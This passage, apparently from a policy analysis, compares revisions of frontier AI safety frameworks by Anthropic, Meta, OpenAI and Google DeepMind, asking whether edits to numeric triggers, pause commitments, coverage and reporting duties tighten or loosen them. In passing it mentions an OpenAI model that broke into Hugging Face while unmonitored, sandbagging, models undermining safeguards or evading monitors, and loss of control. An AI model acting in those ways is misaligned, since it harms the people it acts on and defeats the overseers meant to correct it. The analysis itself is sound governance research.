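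Anthropic's own estimates, quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, suggest how often that would happen. Between 2018 and 2024, computing power for frontier models grew about 4.2-fold a year, and better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8. Together they multiply effective compute by about 11.8 a year, excluding improvements made after training, which the trigger did not count. At that pace, a fourfold rise takes log 4 ÷ log 11.8 = 0.56 years, or nearly seven months, so the six-month interval would usually end first. If progress were twice as fast, a fourfold rise would take about three and a half months, and the trigger would go off well before the six months were up. The trigger was thus a safeguard against unusually fast progress, or against a single new model much bigger than the last, and the six-month interval does not replace it in those cases.

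The calendar improves on the old text in one respect. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would "routinely" check whether the fourfold rise or the six months had been reached, and would run a full assessment if so. The reviewer pointed out that "routinely" doesn't specify an interval. If Anthropic checked every two months, a check at five and a half months would find no assessment due, and the next check would come at seven and a half months. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team replied that the policy already promised a full assessment at least every six months, and the reviewer accepted that this was surely the intention. With a fixed reporting calendar, readers no longer have to rely on intentions. The edit tightens the policy in some ways and loosens it in others, but the loosening affects more dangerous situations.

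### Numbers let other people check

The main argument for coding these edits as loosenings is that a number makes a breach visible. Anthropic's three-day delay in testing counted as a breach only because its policy specified three months rather than "regularly". An employee or auditor can report a missed numeric requirement without first establishing what the policy means. A violation of California's act is also harder to prove when the framework contains only a general phrase.

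The strength of this argument depends on who could check the number. Effective compute is internal data, so outsiders could never check Anthropic's fourfold trigger without the company's help. xAI's number came from a published honesty test, which anyone with access to a released model can run. By this standard, the public lost more from xAI's revision than from the other three.

Critics made a similar complaint when Anthropic published version 2.0. A researcher at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, called it weaker and vaguer than version 1.0. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* agrees that it was vaguer, but considers it weaker only in some places. By that account, the AI research threshold was much higher and the standard for deployment safeguards had slipped, but the security standard was no weaker. In a comment on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*,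 another reader called the new version "more subjective, qualitative, and ambiguous", and said employees would design the evaluations as they went along and send their findings to a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy. Anthropic has since replaced version 2.0, but these criticisms show that readers were worried about who would exercise the new discretion as well as about the missing detail.

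### Some of the numbers were poor

A poorly chosen numeric trigger can be worse than sensible qualitative judgment. A developer whose model must score below 1 in 2 for dishonesty on a published test can train it on similar questions until it passes, without making it more honest anywhere else. A developer with a fourfold trigger can stop a training run at 3.9 times to avoid reaching it. There is no evidence that xAI or Anthropic did either, but the incentive exists whenever the developer knows the number in advance and controls the measurement.

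Other numeric triggers depend on something nobody can measure. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning that a model should pass its tests only if it would take at least six times as much effective compute to make it dangerous. The next test would come after a fourfold increase, leaving a 1.5-fold margin. To apply the buffer, Anthropic had to predict what a model trained with six times the effective compute would be able to do. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions" instead.

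In that domain, giving up the number would have changed the text but not what the company did, which is a good reason to call such a revision neutral in practice. But Anthropic was able to find the gap when it reviewed its own conduct against the policy because the policy contained a number. It also expected that it might need quantitative predictions later, when capabilities improve less smoothly. The admission shows that the buffer was premature, but not that a vaguer promise would have been just as useful.

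A number can also look precise while the thing it counts is vague. Version 1.0 set one threshold for autonomy at a 50 percent success rate on a group of tasks. When Anthropic later used five sample tasks as an early warning, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused the company of relabelling a real threshold. Another commenter reread the policy and concluded that the 50 percent applied to a broad class of tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours, and that the five were only samples from that class. The author then withdrew the accusation. The exact percentage had not kept an attentive outsider from misjudging whether the company had broken its policy.

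Anthropic's February 2026 announcement supports this argument less directly. The company had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating entry-level AI research, a threshold it has since reworded. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The threshold described a job and contained no number, so the episode cannot show that numeric thresholds fail. It suggests that some of the most important capabilities have no good numeric measure, and that judgment becomes less reliable as models approach a threshold. Anthropic responded by publishing a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that readers could examine the company's reasoning.

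### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have long debated the same choice. Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes the two by when someone decides what the law requires. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers settle its content before anyone drives, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard because a court decides afterwards what was excessive. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it makes more sense when the same kind of case comes up often.

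This reasoning favours standards less now than it did when each developer released one or two very different models a year. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026, as Faisal notes, and a company that makes the same decision four times in five weeks has more use for a threshold it has fixed in advance. Kaplow also warns against comparing a crude rule with a sophisticated standard, since rules can be as detailed as their drafters like. If the fourfold trigger missed important models, Anthropic could have added triggers instead of dropping it.

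The philosopher Frederick Schauer explains in *Playing by the Rules* (1991) why even a good rule gets some cases wrong. A rule is a generalisation that serves a purpose. If a restaurant bans dogs so that customers can eat in peace, the ban is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet dogs and under-inclusive because it lets in other noisy animals. The fourfold trigger is over-inclusive when a developer uses the extra computing power to make a model better at translation, and under-inclusive when a smaller model picks up a dangerous skill.

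Judgment can correct both kinds of error, but for Schauer a rule also limits the power of the person applying it, so it matters who that person is. In Kaplow's example, a court decides whether the driver's speed was excessive, whereas in most safety frameworks the developer judges its own conduct. Google leaves it to an "appropriate governance function" within the company to determine whether a safety case is adequate, and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". A practical reason for this arrangement is that the developer's staff know the model best. But the same qualitative wording could tighten a framework if an independent body applied it and loosen it if the developer does.

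### Ten models and two judges

Suppose a developer trains ten models, three of which need a full assessment. A numeric rule flags four models, including two of those three. The rule therefore detects two thirds of the models that need assessment, and replacing it with judgment improves detection only if the judge detects more than two thirds.

Suppose a conscientious judge recognises 90 percent of the models that need a full assessment and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, while a judge under pressure to release models recognises 40 percent and wrongly flags 5 percent. These rates are averages over many groups of ten models.

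| | Numeric rule | Conscientious judge | Pressured judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models assessed that need it (of 3) | 2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Models missed | 1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Unnecessary assessments (of 7) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

The conscientious judge does better than the rule in every row. The pressured judge saves the developer some unnecessary work but misses most of the dangerous models, and misses all three about one time in five. An outsider who sees only that the developer assessed few models cannot tell whether the judge was pressured or few models were dangerous that year.

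The outsider usually does not know which judge is in charge. If p is the probability that the judge is conscientious, the expected detection rate is 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p), which exceeds the rule's two thirds only when p is above about 0.53. Someone who thinks the two judges are equally likely should therefore slightly prefer to keep the rule. The case for keeping it would be stronger if pressure on the judge were greatest just after a rival's release, because the judge would then be least reliable about the newest and most capable models.

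The developer can use both the rule and the judge by assessing every model that either one flags. This catches 2.9 of the three models on average with the conscientious judge and 2.4 with the pressured one, but it also leads to between two and three unnecessary assessments. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy worked this way, with numeric triggers and a Responsible Scaling Officer who could also call for a full assessment at any time. A developer can therefore make more room for judgment without deleting the number, so its reasons for deleting it need to be the burden of extra assessments or a problem with the number itself.

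### Facts to record about a lost number

A coder can judge whether an edit of this kind is a loosening partly by whether anyone could measure the old number, and who could. Removing a test score that outsiders can reproduce reduces accountability, but removing a sixfold improvement in unspecified "performance" may not.

The coder should also find out whether the number ever constrained the developer, for instance by delaying a release or forcing an extra round of tests. The frameworks seldom contain this information. It is more likely to be in the reports developers publish with each model, which Zhu's collection leaves out. A number that never visibly stopped anything may still have had an effect, because the developer may have changed the model to meet it.

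When judgment replaces a numeric trigger, it matters more who decides. That could be "the company", a named officer, the board or an outside reviewer, and a revision can change who it is without drawing attention to the change. In version 3.0 of its framework, Google replaced three named councils with the "appropriate governance function", so readers can no longer tell from the framework who is responsible.

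Finally, the coder should record whether the developer publishes reasons for its judgments and whether it has promised to. Google publishes long safety reports on its models, but version 3.0 of its framework promises much less. Google "aims" to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a threshold and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework makes published Risk Reports part of the policy.

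The coder can mark a revision "weakened" with some confidence if outsiders could measure the old numeric trigger, the trigger had affected a release, and the developer has replaced it with an unexplained internal decision. If nobody could measure the trigger and the developer now publishes its reasoning, "indeterminate" is a better description until there is a record of how the developer uses its discretion.

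## Wider definitions paired with softer safeguards

Some revisions are mixed because they extend a framework to more models or risks but require less of the developer for each one. Some models that the old version didn't cover become subject to safeguards, while models it did cover get weaker ones. Whether the revision makes the framework stricter or looser overall depends on how much each group of models matters.

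### Meta's revision of April 2026

Meta described the second version of its framework as "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). According to the change log in Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the measure for models at the High risk threshold changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the measure at the Critical threshold changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Zhu coded the change at the High threshold as weakened and flagged it as mixed. Across the revision, Zhu found 11 commitments weakened, removed or relocated, 13 strengthened and 57 added, the most additions of any revision in the study.

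Meta's framework now covers more kinds of risk and more models. The first version dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons. The second adds loss of control, which Meta defines as a situation where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain that ability. A model now counts as "Frontier AI" if Meta trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations, or if it is likely to be more capable in a listed risk area than Meta's existing models or the most advanced models.

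The Critical trigger is wider too. Under the Meta (2025) version, a model was Critical only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. The Center for AI Policy objected in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* that this wording might exempt a dangerous model if a rival's model or a small group of human experts could do the same thing. A model is now also Critical if developing it further could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor.

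The table compares the two versions for five models.

| Model | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives significant help towards a biological weapon, with safeguards that nobody has validated | No release | No deployment |
| Gives the same help, with validated safeguards | No release, on a literal reading | Deployment allowed |
| Can evade its monitors, but has no special skill with weapons or hacking | Outside the listed risks | Deployment only with validated safeguards, if Meta rates it High |
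| Took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but is weaker than rivals' best models | Outside the framework | Inside the framework |
| Gives significant help only towards a nuclear weapon | Outside the listed risks | An "emerging" risk with no threshold |

The second row loosens the framework for the most dangerous models only if "Do not release" ruled out release even after mitigation. Under the old framework, Meta also had to reduce the risk of a High model "to moderate levels", and it could release Moderate models. Meta assessed the risk that remained after mitigation before its leadership decided on a release. It could therefore probably have released a High model once the safeguards worked, since reducing the risk to a level that allowed release would otherwise have had little point. On that reading, the new text mostly makes explicit what the old one permitted, and it is stricter in requiring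 Meta to validate the safeguards as well as implement them. A coder who reads "we will not release" literally will disagree, so the baseline for this mixed change is also contested.

Meta loosened its security rules more clearly. It used to limit access to a High model to "a core research team", and access to a Critical model to a small number of experts. It now promises to start "protocols for heightened access controls" in both cases, which could give many more employees access. In the change log, Meta mentions security processes "commensurate with the threshold" but not the loss of these limits. A coder who relied on the log would therefore focus on the release rule, where the loosening is debatable, and miss the clearer loosening of the security rules.

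At the Critical level, the old text required Meta to pause development and investigate as soon as a model appeared to uniquely enable a threat scenario. The new table allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". The accompanying prose is stricter and requires completed risk assessments and safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. More models now count as Critical, and Meta keeps most of its earlier obligation if the prose governs but gains more freedom in handling these models if the table does.

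For loss of control, even a weak duty tightens the framework, because there was none before. Meta's illustrative criteria for accepting this risk include a score of at least 40 percent on MASK, the honesty test that xAI used. If that is an honesty score, a model could lie in up to 60 percent of cases and still pass, which is laxer than xAI's old limit. However, Meta does specify how to measure whether AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates", a phrase that Google used without giving a measure. Meta looks for new benchmarks that models saturate within six months of publication, in several fields and at least twice in each field within 18 months.

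### What counts as a new risk

Meta also changed its criteria for which outcomes the framework covers. One of the four criteria is that an outcome must be "net new", meaning nobody could cause it with existing tools and resources. Under the original wording, a risk could drop out of the framework because AI had already made it common. If a rival released a model that helped people make a weapon, that model would become an existing tool, and the outcome would no longer be net new.

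The 2026 version closes this gap by comparing against a world "without access to general-purpose AI", a tightening that the change log omits. The practical effect is less certain because the same document defines uplift studies (experiments on how much a model helps people with a task) as comparisons with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models. A risk could therefore stay on Meta's list while each new model appears to add little to it.

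Meta had already widened the same criterion in its March 2025 replacement file. The original definition used the words "i.e. at that scale/ by that threat actor/ for that cost" to explain what it meant for an outcome to be out of reach. Meta changed "i.e." to "e.g.", which made these three respects examples rather than a complete list. If a group could already make a pathogen in two years and AI cut this to two weeks, with no change in scale or cost, only the March wording would clearly allow Meta to call that outcome new.

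Zhu coded this edit as not material, probably because the codebook excludes most definitions. But the edit could bring a whole risk under the framework, which would matter more than many changes to individual duties.

In the same replacement file, Meta limited the framework to models that exceed the frontier, excluding those that only match it. Under that rule, a company that stayed slightly behind its rivals would never have had a model in scope. The unannounced revision therefore covered a wider range of risks but a narrower range of models.

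Part of the widening that Meta announced in 2026 restores coverage that it had removed without notice a year earlier. Meta's change log gives the old definition as models "that exceed" the most advanced ones, which is the March 2025 wording, and its only entry for 2025 is the initial version in February. The expansion from the February 2025 text to the April 2026 text is therefore smaller than the one the change log describes.

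The other March edit changed the non-release rule to refer to "a threat scenario" instead of "a catastrophic outcome". The original document's table of thresholds already defined High in terms of a threat scenario, so a coder who treats the table as authoritative could read the edit as making the rule consistent with the table rather than changing when it applies.

### OpenAI's move from four categories to three

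The beta Preparedness Framework (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four categories of risk. Version 2 lists eight but sets thresholds for only three, called Tracked Categories, where reaching a threshold requires safeguards. OpenAI commits to studying the other five, called Research Categories.

| Category in the beta | What happened in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Still tracked |
| CBRN threats | Biological and chemical still tracked, nuclear and radiological moved to research |
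| Persuasion | Dropped |
| Model autonomy | AI self-improvement tracked, long-range autonomy and autonomous replication moved to research |
| No separate category | Sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests) and undermining safeguards added to research |

The number of named risks in OpenAI's framework rose from four to eight, but the number with binding thresholds fell from four to three. The second count better reflects what OpenAI must do, because under a Research Category, a model could become very good at copying itself to other computers without triggering any safeguard. The first count still has some value, since OpenAI can turn a Research Category into a tracked one as its tests improve.

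OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Requiring all five criteria keeps the list manageable, but it excludes severe risks that nobody can yet measure, which are among those a broad framework would be most useful for catching.

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion drew particular criticism. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that society must deal with many aspects of persuasion, but argues that OpenAI should still track the extreme cases. In the beta framework, even the High level described roughly the skill of someone who could change a whole country. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later.

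In May 2026, OpenAI partly restored the topic of harmful manipulation by including it in the risk tiers of its separate Frontier Governance Framework. Zhu did not consult that document when coding version 2 because it appeared thirteen months later. This is the right choice for describing the 2025 revision, but the code no longer covers everything OpenAI has promised about manipulation.

Version 2 also removed the Low and Medium levels. Medium ratings had been useful warnings. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that OpenAI rated o1-preview and o1-mini Medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats. Under version 2, a similar model gets no rating unless it reaches High.

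The requirements at High also differ between categories. OpenAI improved on the beta by adding safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions, but ailabwatch points out that only the cybersecurity category triggers them. A model that reaches High for AI self-improvement requires security controls but not these safeguards, even though it could be doing much of the company's research.

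### The exemption for derived models

A footnote in version 2 narrows the framework. According to Zhu, OpenAI will "ordinarily" add no safety measures for a model made by distilling, fine-tuning or quantising another one if the original had not reached High. OpenAI's twelve-item change log does not mention the footnote, and Zhu cites it as an example of a silent weakening.

The three techniques carry different risks. Quantising a model stores its numbers less precisely to save memory, which rarely makes it more capable. Distilling trains a model to imitate another, usually larger, one, and the copy is usually weaker. Fine-tuning trains a model further on selected material and can give it new skills. If OpenAI took a model just below its High threshold for biology and fine-tuned it for drug companies on laboratory protocols, the result might cross that threshold.

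The word "ordinarily" means OpenAI may test such a model but doesn't have to. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to run evaluations as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change in capability, which would cover this case. "Weakened" therefore seems the right code, although the loosening matters mainly for fine-tuned models.

Meta's 2026 framework has a narrower version of the same idea. It presumes that a model with "non-material" modifications keeps the risk level of the original, and it requires at least equivalent safeguards. This lets Meta avoid repeating tests after small changes without exempting all fine-tuning.

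### The rewrite that OpenAI announced in August 2026

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten Preparedness Framework, so there is no new text to compare with version 2. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on 18 November, describes the company's practice without setting out a new framework. It covers isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse after release.

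OpenAI's announced changes so far both widen the coverage of its monitoring and strengthen the duties attached to it. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of frontier models and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as a model it calls Sol, and for every use of Astra with tools. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

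These measures will make the rewrite harder to code. If the new framework requires monitoring only for models at the Critical level, it will be stricter than version 2 on monitoring but looser than OpenAI's practice since August. The correct code would still be "strengthened", but only readers who know about the August measures would see that OpenAI had promised less than it was already doing.

### New domains and levels at Google DeepMind

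Google DeepMind added a risk domain in version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. According to Flynn and colleagues, the new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google also expanded its treatment of misalignment by adding protocols for models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Its previous approach was exploratory and focused on detecting when models had begun to reason deceptively.

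A model that reaches the manipulation threshold needs a safety case review before an external launch. This is a gain over version 2.0, which had no such threshold. But Google relaxed some safety case duties in the same revision. It made updates to safety cases optional and replaced a list of the information used in monitoring after release with only the phrase "post-market monitoring". It also allowed the risk from competitors' models to inform its deployment decisions.

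Version 3.0 is therefore stricter for a highly manipulative model and looser for a model that can help with biological weapons, a risk version 2.0 already covered. Zhu found that this revision weakened, removed or relocated 17 commitments, strengthened 7 and added 8. These figures count edits, so they do not show whether one new domain outweighs several optional updates.

Version 3.1 is more plausibly a tightening than 3.0, because its tracked capability levels sit below the existing critical levels instead of replacing them. If the duties at the critical levels stay the same, a new lower level can only add to what Google must do. By Zhu's count, version 3.1 weakened, removed or relocated 6 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 11, which fits a tightening better than the figures for 3.0 do.

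The tracked levels could still obscure a loosening that began in version 3.0. In that version, Google redefined its critical levels to identify the threats that warrant "the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". If this raised a critical level, a model that reached it under version 2.0 might reach only the tracked level under 3.1. A coder who compared only 3.0 and 3.1 would record a new level and no loosening. Comparing the definitions in 2.0 with those in 3.1 would show whether any models had moved down to a tracked level.

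### Three models at level 3 or six at level 2

An invented example shows how the direction depends on weights. Suppose the old rule requires level-3 safeguards for three models, and the new rule requires level-2 safeguards for those three and three more. Models outside the rule have no required safeguards and count as level 0. The levels total 3 × 3 = 9 under the old rule and 6 × 2 = 12 under the new one, a rise of 3.

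This total treats all six models as equally important. Let each of the original three count w times as much as a newly covered model. The original models each lose one level and the new ones each gain two, so the change in the total is

3 × w × (2 − 3) + 3 × (2 − 0) = 6 − 3w.

| Weight of an original model | Old total | New total | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | +3 |
| 2 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
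| 5 | 45 | 36 | −9 |

The sign changes at a weight of 2. One sensible weight is the ratio of the harm expected from an original model without safeguards to the harm expected from a newly covered model without them. The original models should normally get more weight because the developer had singled them out as dangerous.

The calculation also assumes that level 3 is worth one and a half times as much as level 2, but the labels don't guarantee this. If level 3 prevents 90 percent of the expected harm and level 2 prevents 60 percent, the break-even weight is still 2. But if level 2 prevents only 30 percent, the new rule is worse even when all six models count equally, because it prevents 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 units of harm, while the old rule prevented 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. Safeguard levels are usually only a ranking, so when they are added up, the apparent direction of the change can depend on how the developer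 numbered them.

The break-even weight also depends on the number of newly covered models, rising from 2 to 6 if there are nine instead of three. A large expansion can therefore justify a modest loss of protection for the most dangerous models. To judge whether it does, a coder needs to know how many models the wider definition covers, because a new category adds no protection until a model falls into it.

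A similar calculation works for Meta's revision, using commitments instead of models. The revision strengthened or added 70 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 11. The two groups would balance only if each of the 11 counted about 6.4 times as much as each of the 70. A rule on releasing a dangerous model could plausibly deserve that much weight relative to a promise to explain redactions in a report, but the ratio is too high for many of the other changes.

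### Breadth against depth

The best argument for wide coverage is that developers misjudge which models are dangerous. According to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in Constantin's report, the company was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. Stricter safeguards for models that OpenAI already considered dangerous would not have helped, but even light monitoring of a wider group of models might have.

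To include such mistakes in the invented example, suppose an original model counts five times as much as a newly covered one, but each newly covered model has a probability q of being just as dangerous as the originals. Its average weight is then 1 + 4q, and the expected change in the total is 6 × (1 + 4q) − 15 = 24q − 9. The new rule is better only if q is above 37.5 percent. A developer that misjudged its models this often would have a serious problem with its evaluations, so the possibility of such mistakes does not by itself justify weakening the safeguards on known dangers. With thirty newly covered models instead of three, however, the new rule would be better even if the developer had misjudged none of them.

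Softer requirements might also make developers more willing to admit that a model is dangerous. If the only response to a High rating is to withhold the model, staff have a strong reason to rate it Moderate. Under Meta's original framework, senior decision-makers gave the assessment final approval, and Meta acknowledged that no definitive numerical measure existed. A rating that allows release with safeguards is easier to accept. But OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though the stricter requirements left many of its research workloads paused, so strict requirements do not always prevent an honest rating.

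However, deploying a model with mitigations works only if they hold up against people trying to defeat them, while withholding the model works even if its safeguards fail. Meta gives an example of a test result it would accept for biological risks: the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time, or at least 40 percent when the questioner uses typical techniques for getting around safeguards. Passing this test would not be enough to release a High model, because Meta also requires strong evidence that the safeguards are robust. Still, a determined attacker could get many unsafe answers from a model that meets the 40 percent threshold.

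The loss is greatest when a developer releases a model's weights, which anyone can then download and run. Meta tests such releases on the assumption that attackers can train the model further, which may remove its safeguards. Meta also cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Moving from a ban to conditional release should therefore count for much more when a dangerous model has open weights than when Meta runs it on its own servers and can switch it off.

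Developers rarely have to weaken existing safeguards in a framework to widen its definitions. They can apply a light duty to newly covered models and keep the strict duty for those already covered. Google did this if its critical levels kept their force when it added tracked levels. Testing more models takes staff and computing power, which may be a reason to keep the new duty light, but that does not explain why a wider definition should give more employees access to a High model.

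## Firm limits exchanged for reporting duties and competitor conditions

Meta and OpenAI widened their frameworks while softening some safeguards, so a coder could weigh one set of safeguards against another. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, is harder to assess because Anthropic gave up several limits on what it may train and release, and took on duties to explain its decisions in public. Supporters and critics mostly agree about which commitments changed, but not about whether the policy became stronger or weaker.

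### What Anthropic removed and what it added

Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy tied each capability threshold to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards in time, it would pause. Anthropic presented the policy as a public promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until the company could keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that version 3.0 drops that language. Version 3.0 also drops the last resort of deleting a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if Anthropic could not secure them even with interim measures.

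Under Zhu's outcome codes, the main changes would look like this:

| Commitment | Code |
|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards cannot keep the risk acceptable | Removed |
| Delete weights that Anthropic cannot secure | Removed |
| Protect the most dangerous models against theft by states | Relocated to non-binding recommendations for the whole industry |
| Make an "affirmative case" for safety once a model can do an entry-level researcher's job | Relocated to the same recommendations, at a higher threshold |
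| Publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Added |
| Maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals | Added |
| Obtain an outside review of some Risk Reports | Added |
| Delay a highly capable model in certain competitive situations | Added |

The firm limits that Anthropic dropped concern future models. The company kept the ASL-3 protections it activated in May 2025, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls against theft. It now promises to maintain or improve them whatever its rivals do.

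Risk Reports go further than the documents Anthropic already published with each model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires them to cover all public models and internal models that pose significant extra risk. Each report must assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. Reporting was not entirely new, since version 2.0 of the policy had introduced reports on capabilities and safeguards.

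The Roadmap sets goals in security, alignment, safeguards and policy, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The duty to obtain an outside review is firmer, but it applies only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version redacts so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. For now, a model counts as highly capable if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

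### The case for the exchange

Anthropic's main argument is that one company cannot make AI safe by pausing alone. If it paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. It says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

The old thresholds had also proved harder to apply than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and rivals to act, but it could not persuade them with ambiguous evidence.

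Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defends it on broader grounds. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) describes his view that a company that binds itself years ahead has to choose its commitments with too little information and may later regret them. Williams and Freund report that another of Anthropic's reasons was that the threat of a pause gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

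Williams and Freund's view of the revision was "rather negative" at first but became more positive. They think it is "better to be honest about constraints" than to retain promises the company won't follow. In their analysis, Anthropic had three options: keep the pause commitment and honour it, keep it but use an existing escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. They reject the second because it would tempt Anthropic to argue that its contribution to the risk was small when it wasn't.

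That temptation remains in version 3.0, since Anthropic can use a Risk Report to justify going ahead on exactly those grounds. Approval by the board and the Trust is a check only if they are prepared to refuse. Anthropic also could have been honest without giving up so much. Williams and Freund themselves suggest firm commitments it could easily have added, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

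### Broken promises and moved goalposts

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, welcomes the candour but argues that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who once told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, accepts much of this. He thinks the policy's first version and many employees' statements presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, which "merits criticism".

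Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to amend the policy. That is a defence against the charge that it breached the text, but not against the complaint about the impression it gave. The baseline is therefore contested, and a coder who reads version 2.2 as a promise to pause will record a larger loss than one who reads it as a statement of current intentions.

The objection is also less about direction than it seems. Habryka calls the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks abandoning it was right, but wants Anthropic held accountable for having promised it. Someone who agrees should also trust the new commitments less, since Anthropic can amend them and revised the policy four more times by July. But they should not distrust every commitment equally. Publishing a report is far less of a burden on a company than stopping a training run, so the company has less reason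 to abandon the duty to report.

Other commenters objected to Anthropic treating politics as outside its control. I.M.J. McInnis argued that if competition was forcing the company to give up useful safety measures, it should be "screaming from the rooftops" about it. Williams and Freund argued more mildly that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should, by its own logic, support regulation more vigorously.

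In July 2026, a panel of seven outside experts criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping their pledges to pause, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which graded nine companies. The institute's summary attributes to reviewers in general the claim that this has "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but its detailed findings attribute those words to one reviewer, who was writing about Anthropic. The panel still gave Anthropic's framework the highest mark of the nine, B-minus. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that several of the panellists share its concerns.

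The charge fits one of Anthropic's edits particularly well. Version 3.0 dropped the threshold for automating entry-level research and kept only a higher one. That same month, Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to show that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the lower threshold. However, Thomas says that staff were discussing a policy of this kind by January 2025, about a year before that model's release. Anthropic did drop the threshold as its models approached it, but it had probably planned the change before they got close.

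### Safeguards that depend on rivals

Some of the disagreement concerns clauses that let a developer's safeguards depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic had one from the start, but version 1.0 let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From version 2.0, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If Anthropic did so, it would have to invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

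Appendix A of version 3.0 specifies when Anthropic must meet a high standard, rather than when it may lower one. The table compares what versions 2.2 and 3.0 require for a highly capable model when Anthropic cannot yet provide the safeguards that version 2.2 would have required.

| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have such a model | Delay | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead |
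| Strong evidence that all those with such models contain the risk well | Delay | Delay until its own safeguards match theirs |
| One has passed the threshold without equivalent safeguards | May go ahead, while pressing for regulation | May go ahead, with its reasons in a Risk Report |
| Not enough evidence to tell | Delay | No duty to delay |

Two claims about version 3.0 are easy to confuse. The first is that Anthropic only made explicit a way out it already had. The third row supports this, because a careless rival would have released Anthropic from its old safeguards anyway. The second is that the new policy permits less safety in absolute terms. The last row supports this, because Anthropic may now proceed when it cannot tell what its rivals are doing, whereas the old default was to wait.

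How much the change of default matters depends on how often the evidence is unclear, and Anthropic says that "in many cases" it will not have enough information to determine which scenario applies. Clear evidence that no rival is close would be especially hard to find, because developers seldom reveal what their unreleased models can do. The change is therefore a substantial loosening, even if the old pause was always conditional.

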